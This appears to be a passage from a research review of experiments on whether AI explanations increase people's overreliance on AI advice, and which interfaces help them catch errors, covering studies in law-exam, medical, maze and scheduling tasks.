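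Adding reasons for the other answer may not be enough to fix a one-sided explanation. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing reasons for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. In the occupation experiment, the colors marked words pointing to either job, and participants still became no better at catching errors. Seeing both sides may help only when readers can tell which side is stronger.

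Even when a second argument helps, its effect doesn't show which cause was responsible. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe how people who explain one hypothetical outcome come to think it more likely. In their experiments, this bias shrank when people explained two outcomes, provided the alternative seemed plausible. These participants received no new evidence, so imagining an alternative may be enough to reduce the bias.

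### The effort of checking

Checking an answer takes time, and skipping it can be sensible. Roughly, a check is worthwhile if

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (value of avoiding the error) > effort of checking

A satisfying explanation can make readers think an AI's advice is less likely to be wrong, even if the AI makes just as many mistakes. Other explanations make errors easier to see, so checking the advice takes less effort. In experiments with mazes, this reduced overreliance.

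If this account is right, people will check less after reading a satisfying explanation. Kim and colleagues found that explanations sharply reduced follow-up questions, and Warren and colleagues found that people with written explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. Eye-tracking can show more directly what people look at, and researchers have used it with nurse schedulers.

A person who already believes an answer has no reason to check it, so less checking may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

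*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives some idea of how often people question an AI outside the laboratory. It analyzes 368,644 cases from real conversations in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on without doing either in the rest.

Users who carried on did not necessarily believe the answer. Some may have checked it elsewhere, which would not appear in the records. A language model sorted the replies. One person reviewed a sample of those it had labeled as checking or challenging and agreed with about 90% of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and these people may not be typical users.

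Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These skeptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks. The effort account would predict this if people with a technical problem have more to lose from a wrong answer, or find out sooner that it doesn't work.

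Checking the chatbot's claims was probably inconvenient in many of these conversations. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms. The second may be too low, because the saved records can leave out links that users saw. Still, to check a claim that "research shows" something, with no link, a user has to search for the research or ask the same chatbot again.

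If such phrases worked as cues, users should question answers containing them less often. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned these answers more often, after adjusting for topic, length and model. But chatbots may appeal to authority more often when the answer is disputed, and users would question those answers anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

### How much the answer does by itself

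Perhaps people accept advice mostly because an AI gave it, and the explanation adds little. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) tested how much acceptance depends on the quality of the explanation. They asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong for five statements, and rated each statement again.

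One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw poor reasons, which were vague, off topic or supported the opposite conclusion. A third saw plausible reasons written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to argue for both verdicts. The table averages the results for the individual statements.

| Shown with the verdict | Moved toward right verdicts | Moved toward wrong verdicts | Changed sides after right verdicts | Changed sides after wrong verdicts |
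|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 55% | 23% | 26% |
| Poor reasons | 61% | 59% | 25% | 25% |
| Plausible reasons | 66% | 72% | 34% | 37% |

Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that getting any advice often matters more than the reasons given for it. The first row supports this, since more than half of the ratings moved toward a verdict given without reasons. But no group rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the AI.

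Adding plausible reasons to a wrong verdict also raised the share of people who changed sides from 26% to 37%. For three of the statements with wrong verdicts, most people started out on the right side. In all three cases, most were still on the right side after the bare verdict, but most were on the wrong side after plausible reasons.

Poor reasons worked about as well as none, which is further evidence against the idea that any reason will persuade people. The test was imperfect because many of these reasons were obviously bad. Some were about cats when the statement was about humans, and 29% of this group later complained that the reasons did not match the statements. An empty but ordinary-sounding reason, like the one at the photocopier, might have worked better.

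Advice can have a very large effect when people know little about the question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films. Some participants could get advice from a language model. The researchers had chosen the questions to confuse the model, so its advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, with 310 people, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In the other four, it fell from a lower starting share, between 17% and 36% when nothing was at stake, to between 1% and 6%.

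Participants who could get advice were also more confident than those who could not (76 out of 100, compared with 30) and less often right (9.2% compared with 27.5%). They could not know that the AI was almost always wrong. If the AI had been reliable, giving its answer instead of "I don't know" would have been a good choice.

These experiments did not compare groups that saw the same advice with and without reasons, so the fall from 44% to 3% is not evidence of what explanations do. The advice went slightly beyond a bare answer, running to a sentence or two and often including invented details, such as yellow shirts and black shorts for a team that wears white and red. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent wording, trust in AI, or the ease of accepting a ready-made answer could explain the result.

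When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often where it was optional, and their accuracy with AI rose by five to seven points. This suggests that some of the uncritical acceptance came from a lack of motivation, as the effort account would predict. But even with this incentive, people with AI said "I don't know" at most 8% of the time.

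A bare answer is much less persuasive when people are already confident. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues picked, for each of 420 students, the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had an AI recommend the wrong answer. A one-line message stating that answer persuaded 17% of the students, while a conversation in which GPT-4.5 argued for it persuaded 42%. The model could also reply to objections and was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, so the reasons it gave may not explain the whole difference.

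The conversations may also have been informative. In earlier rounds where the AI disagreed with them, students who got no feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% and 32% after a one-line message. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.9 for conversations and −0.2 for messages, so the students told true answers from false ones better when they could hear the argument. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the gap between true and false answers was small in the students' first conversation (65% and 59%).

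### Which causes the experiments can separate

The evidence counts heavily against the strict version of the cue account. Every group with an explanation received some kind of reason, yet acceptance still depended on which words the AI highlighted and whether its reasons were plausible. A weaker version could still hold for ordinary-sounding reasons when little is at stake, as in many online experiments. Some participants saw the same answers without reasons, so the effect of the answer can be separated from that of the explanation. The answer alone accounts for much of the acceptance, and plausible reasons raise it further.

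The effects of imagination, fluency and one-sided evidence are much harder to tell apart, because a plausible paragraph in favor of one answer makes that answer easy to picture, reads smoothly and leaves out the other side. A better test would warn readers that the model had written an equally good argument for the other answer, without showing them that argument. The warning should remove most of the effect if people overestimate how much a good argument proves, but the effect should persist if it comes from having pictured the answer as true.

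The effect of checking effort is hard to isolate for a different reason. When people check less after reading an explanation and accept a wrong answer, they may have missed the error because they checked less, or they may have checked less because the explanation had already convinced them. To tell which happened, researchers have to vary how much work checking takes while keeping the explanation equally convincing.

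## Whether professional expertise and AI experience protect people

Most participants in the experiments so far were paid online volunteers working on unfamiliar questions. Professionals might do better because they can compare an explanation with what they already know, which should improve their discrimination (*d*′). But they might just be more reluctant to take advice. They would then reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, which would raise *c* without changing *d*′.

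### Screening innovation proposals

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. Participants made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 real proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, the proposals came from a 2024 global health competition, and the participants were 72 experts and 156 community screeners without special expertise. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation, and a third also saw a written rationale for it.

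In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding a rationale did not improve them further. The 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The standard in both versions was the judgment of a panel of experts, so a "wrong" rejection means that the panel would have advanced the proposal, not that the project later succeeded.

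*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the 2026 version by the technology company Okoone, gives some of the figures. People without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases, compared with roughly 75% in both groups with AI. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mainly affected which recommendations people followed. With a rationale, people followed more of the recommendations to reject. They advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the panel would have advanced.

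In the lending experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, predicted profits also seemed to have most of their effect when the AI predicted a loss. Lane and colleagues suggest that people give negative information more weight, and that rejecting a proposal feels easier to justify when the evidence is thin. Whether a shift toward rejection is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Competition organizers can't easily recover a good project they rejected, while a fraud department might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

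*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that rationales influenced judgments on subjective criteria at all levels of expertise. This finding does not show whether experts were better than community screeners at resisting wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that "AI interaction expertise", which is knowing how to interpret and question what an AI produces, may also matter.

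### Experience with AI

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, give some evidence on whether experience with AI protects people. They analyzed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then with the recommendation of an AI that was right about 11 of them. The recommendation came either without an explanation or with one that showed how much each fact about the student had counted, using color highlighting, a bar chart or text.

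The table covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates using the usual formulas.

| Explanation and AI experience | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| Text, experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | +0.15 |
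| Bar chart, experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| All conditions, no experience | 51.0% | 40.2% | 0.27 | +0.11 |
| All conditions, experience | 47.1% | 32.3% | 0.39 | +0.27 |

People without AI experience followed text explanations about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced people followed them much less often in both cases, so they avoided many errors but also rejected about half of the correct advice. They were slightly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but mainly they were less willing to accept any advice. Experience did not offer the same protection against bar charts containing the same information, which experienced people followed 59.0% of the time when the AI was wrong.

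Spillner and colleagues had planned a different study and analyzed these data after finding that many people barely looked at the explanations. Their statistical model supports the finding that experience weakened the effect of texts on switching. The breakdown by right and wrong advice is only descriptive, and some of its cells must be small because each participant saw just four wrong recommendations. Participants reported their experience only as yes or no, so the study offers little evidence about people such as AI auditors, who examine these systems for a living.

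A result from a later round prompted the analysis. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the obviously wrong option, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and across the study people took only about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. An explanation can't help people notice an error they share with the AI if they don't read it.

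### Nurse schedulers

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant managers who regularly plan shifts. Participants accepted or declined changes that an AI proposed to a shift plan, such as giving a named nurse a day off. Each participant judged one set of six proposals without reasons and one set of six with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

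They accepted an average of 4.44 of the six proposals when the AI gave no explanation and 4.50 when it did (*p* = 0.73). Their confidence hardly changed either, although they generally spoke well of the explanations. The difference was clearer in data from eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the AI's advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were statistically significant.

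Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. This would fit the idea that people rely on explanations instead of checking, but the advice panel also had more text to read. The plan still received most of the attention. The researchers did not vary whether the advice was right, so the study can't show whether looking less at the plan led to missed errors.

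The unchanged acceptance rate is weak evidence that experts resist explanations, because 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The reasons were also very short and mostly restated the purpose of the change, so they contained little that could persuade the planners. Participants who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer proposals, whether or not the proposals came with reasons. The same pattern appears among experienced doctors.

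### Clinicians and a deliberately biased AI

An explanation should be most useful to a professional when it shows that an AI is relying on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models that gave advice, and the explanations were images meant to make the bias visible. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

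Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Although the clinicians were working in their own field and the explanations were designed to expose the bias, the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

A clinician who can diagnose pneumonia may still not know how to read an image that shows what a model relied on. Jabbour said in an article from Michigan Medicine, the hospital system where several of the researchers worked, that clinicians need tools that explain a model's decisions in a way they can understand. The participants answered between April 2022 and January 2023. Later studies have also tested written explanations.

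### Physicians and laypeople judging skin conditions

The largest of these is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In the first of two experiments, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unaided judgment.

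| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to accept its predictions. Compared with confidence alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. At these rates, the explanation would make laypeople more accurate with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

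In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

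The accuracy figures are not good evidence that expertise protected the physicians, because their accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another from the AI has been misled, but the accuracy score stays the same. The laypeople's accuracy could drop much more, since they were right 69.7% of the time unaided on a question with two options.

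The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time and one of their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, although the AI's prediction was right in roughly 80% of cases. Written explanations raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, while the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own reliability, because their confidence was more closely related to their accuracy with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

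Xu and colleagues compared physicians with 320 medical students who judged the same photographs, so the two groups did not differ in task. Participants were called deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and the students were significantly more likely than the physicians to be deferential. But this measure also depends on medical knowledge, because someone who correctly rejects the AI's diagnosis but can't name the disease counts as deferential. The physicians may therefore have been classed as deferential less often because they knew more diseases, not because they were more critical of the AI.

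The physicians also seemed less resistant when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of three or four people.

Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. According to the published version, the explanations raised balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless lesions equal weight, by 2.8 percentage points (*p* = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience. They could have improved by catching more of the AI's errors or by following more of its correct advice.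 Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that physicians too can come to rely on a model when they shouldn't.

### Overriding more often and overriding correctly

Studies of AI advice in general show more clearly how experience changes doctors' behavior. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The table shows what they did when the AI disagreed with them. The last figure for junior residents is calculated from the reported totals.

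| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 65.8% (50 of 76) | 42.3% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84.0% (157 of 187) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 79.7% (188 of 236) | 16.7% (8 of 48) |

Professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as senior residents did, but they were no more likely to be right when they did. Both groups did better than junior residents, so some training helped. When clinicians of any rank accepted the AI's answer, they were right 95.9% of the time, which suggests many of the rejections were mistakes. The numbers of rejections are small, especially among professors.

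*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar reluctance among doctors examining the esophagus for early signs of cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners changed to a wrong decision more often than less experienced ones and were more confident whether or not the AI was right.

A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that more experienced clinicians trust AI less. This is reasonable for them as a group, since they are usually better at the task and need less help. But individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations had mixed effects, and in some studies clinicians who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

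*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes an exception. In a study that deliberately varied whether the advice was right, clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than clinicians without them. The review also linked this study and two others to overreliance or related biases.

In these studies, expertise most consistently made people more willing to override the AI. It can also make them better at checking its answers, as the gap between junior and senior residents suggests, but this probably depends on whether they could have solved the particular case alone. A job title is a poor guide to that. The primary care physicians could name the disease from a photograph in only about one case in nine.

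## Explanations and interfaces that help people catch errors

People who can't solve a problem can sometimes still check a proposed solution. Someone who can't find the way out of a large maze, for example, can still see whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer in this way. On this view, an explanation can sound convincing, or even accurately describe how the AI reached its answer, without helping anyone decide whether to accept it.

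### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a solved puzzle in which the goal is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a coloring for every large network, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each connection once. An explanation can similarly leave the slow search to the AI and the quick check to the person. Debates between AIs are based on a similar hope, that one AI will point out a flaw that a person can then confirm.

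The same explanation format can help people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Highlighted text works well when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm. It works badly when the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, because the same review may end by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find out, which was the original task.

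Some checks can confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If the AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws a valid route, the claim is correct. If the route crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may exist. Some answers can't be checked at all when the person must decide. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

When people can check answers, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes. It is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognize every right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those answers, solve the rest unaided, and reach 82% accuracy. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

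Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's recommendations in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw recommendations and confidence scores without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, which may have influenced their decisions. The five successes also came from particular kinds of task, such as trivia, mazes and multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. A stricter test would vary how easily an explanation lets people check a recommendation while keeping the task the same.

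### Maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people. Their cost-benefit model assumes that people check an AI's advice only when it seems worth the effort. The model therefore predicts that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking much easier than solving the task, and that people check more when a right answer earns them more.

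Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as unaided people in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. Highlighted routes made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits on small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. On large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the routes accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, accuracy would probably not have risen if people had also rejected many more right answers. The routes therefore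 seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and not just made them more cautious.

The result for small mazes fits the model, because people can solve a small maze about as easily as they can check a route through it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the routes to help on medium mazes too, and suggest that those mazes were still not hard enough.

A second experiment came close to separating the effort of checking an explanation from its content. New participants received the routes as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information as a highlighted line but take more work to check because the reader has to trace them step by step. On medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong exits with written directions than with highlighted routes, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

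The researchers then made the AI's mistakes more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the group was small. The method also has limited practical use, because a program that can mark the illegal step could reject the route without a person's help.

The last two experiments supported the other half of the model. In one, 114 people solving large mazes accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the other, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

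The mazes were an unusually favorable case because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and participants had practiced with the AI and learned whether their practice answers were right. Checking a written argument may take as long as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI for the law school admission (LSAT) questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

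### Visual puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations can help on LSAT questions after all. The study compared several kinds of help on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The participants were university students in science and engineering, in groups of 20. Each answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six.

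The table shows the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted and the share of its wrong answers that they recovered from. Recovery is harder than rejection because a person had to reject the AI's answer and also find the right one. The first group's accuracy is calculated from its other two figures.

| Task and help | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
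| Puzzles, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations recovered from fewer errors than any other group with AI help, but the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and each group judged only 80 wrong answers. The groups also saw different mistakes, because the explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a network trained on such puzzles. Every kind of AI help raised people's accuracy far above the 24.6% they reached alone, but no kind was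 significantly better than another.

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones. Participants who saw these explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to outperform the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error. Participants in this group still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

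Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation may account for the difference between the tasks. A reader can compare an argument in words directly with an LSAT passage, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This would fit the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. But the expert explanations, which were also in words, helped much less. They came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and Fok and Weld had classified them as unusable for checking an answer. The newer explanations, by ChatGPT-5, may have made the logic of the questions easier to follow, but the study did not test which of their features helped.

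### Making people think before they accept

Other remedies change the interface instead of the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, habitual decisions, as checklists and time-outs before a diagnosis do in medicine. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and always explained its suggestions.

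The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient to remove, cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same photographs, so those given wrong advice still did much worse, even with forcing. When following the advice also meant choosing the AI's replacement ingredient, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

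Forcing barely changed overall accuracy in finding the ingredient (56% without it and 57% with it). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that they accepted about 72% of correct suggestions without forcing and 67% with it. On these rough figures, discrimination (*d*′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and people became less ready to accept suggestions (*c* rose from about −0.5 to −0.2). Forcing seems to have improved people's judgment somewhat as well as making them more cautious, but because the AI was usually right, the additional correct suggestions they rejected canceled most of the gain.

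The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the study found no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking. Waiting adds a fixed 30 seconds, while deciding first adds the time it takes to do the whole task without help.

People may also resist these designs. When the AI was wrong, participants generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was clearest for those who said they enjoy demanding thinking. In this half of the sample, forcing reduced the share who accepted the AI's suggestion of a wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

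### Disclaimers, highlighted uncertainty and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested other remedies in addition to having people decide before they see advice. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right about half the time.

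The first group saw ordinary advice, which gave an answer and an explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw the explanation without the answer and had to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate, and as accepted if the person moved at least halfway toward it. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

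| Task and advice | Accepted helpful advice | Accepted unhelpful advice | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| LSAT, highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| LSAT, hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Jars, ordinary | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
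| Jars, highlighted uncertainty | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Jars, hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | +0.13 |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer mainly helped people tell right advice from wrong. They accepted less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice. The ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to that for wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer is a fixed sentence that doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. It may have prompted people to examine the argument more closely. But the result is based on only two questions and is one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues report, some of which would reach significance by chance. On the jars, the disclaimer only made people less likely to accept advice overall.

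Highlighting uncertainty mostly had that effect on the LSAT questions too. Acceptance of wrong advice fell, and acceptance of right advice fell by almost as much, though only the first drop was statistically significant. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the ordinary advice. The colors may have misled them, because uncertainty about the next word can come from having several ways to phrase the same fact. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether answers were correct when the uncertainty expressed in the wording matched the model's confidence in the whole answer.

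Hiding the answer had very different effects on the two tasks. On the LSAT questions, people appeared to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, although the ratio between the two acceptance rates did not rise significantly (*p* = 0.09). On the jar task, people had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, and many apparently didn't bother. The share who moved toward helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, and people were no more likely to move halfway toward helpful advice than toward unhelpful advice.

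None of the remedies significantly changed overall performance on either task. People spent significantly longer on advice with highlighted words and longer still on advice with hidden answers, which nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the jars. The disclaimer had the best result and took hardly any extra time, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

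### Links from each claim to its evidence

Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but readers still had to open the source and find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does more of this work. It splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in a set of scientific papers. It also flags claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

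In an experiment with PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers.

Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

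This measure counts changed words, regardless of their content. Someone who corrected one crucial false number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The experiment therefore can't separate PaperTrail's effect on correct claims from its effect on incorrect ones, or show whether it helped people tell them apart. It does show that people can become more suspicious of a model without revising its text more.

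Time pressure may be one reason. Participants had a target of about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half complained of too little time. One reported depending on the AI more because of the limit. Many also found the system slow, and participants rated PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface. Under the cost-benefit model, the flags gave people a reason to check, but checking still took more effort than many were willing or able to spend. Because participants had a target time for both interfaces, the study doesn't reliably show how long thorough checking with PaperTrail would take.

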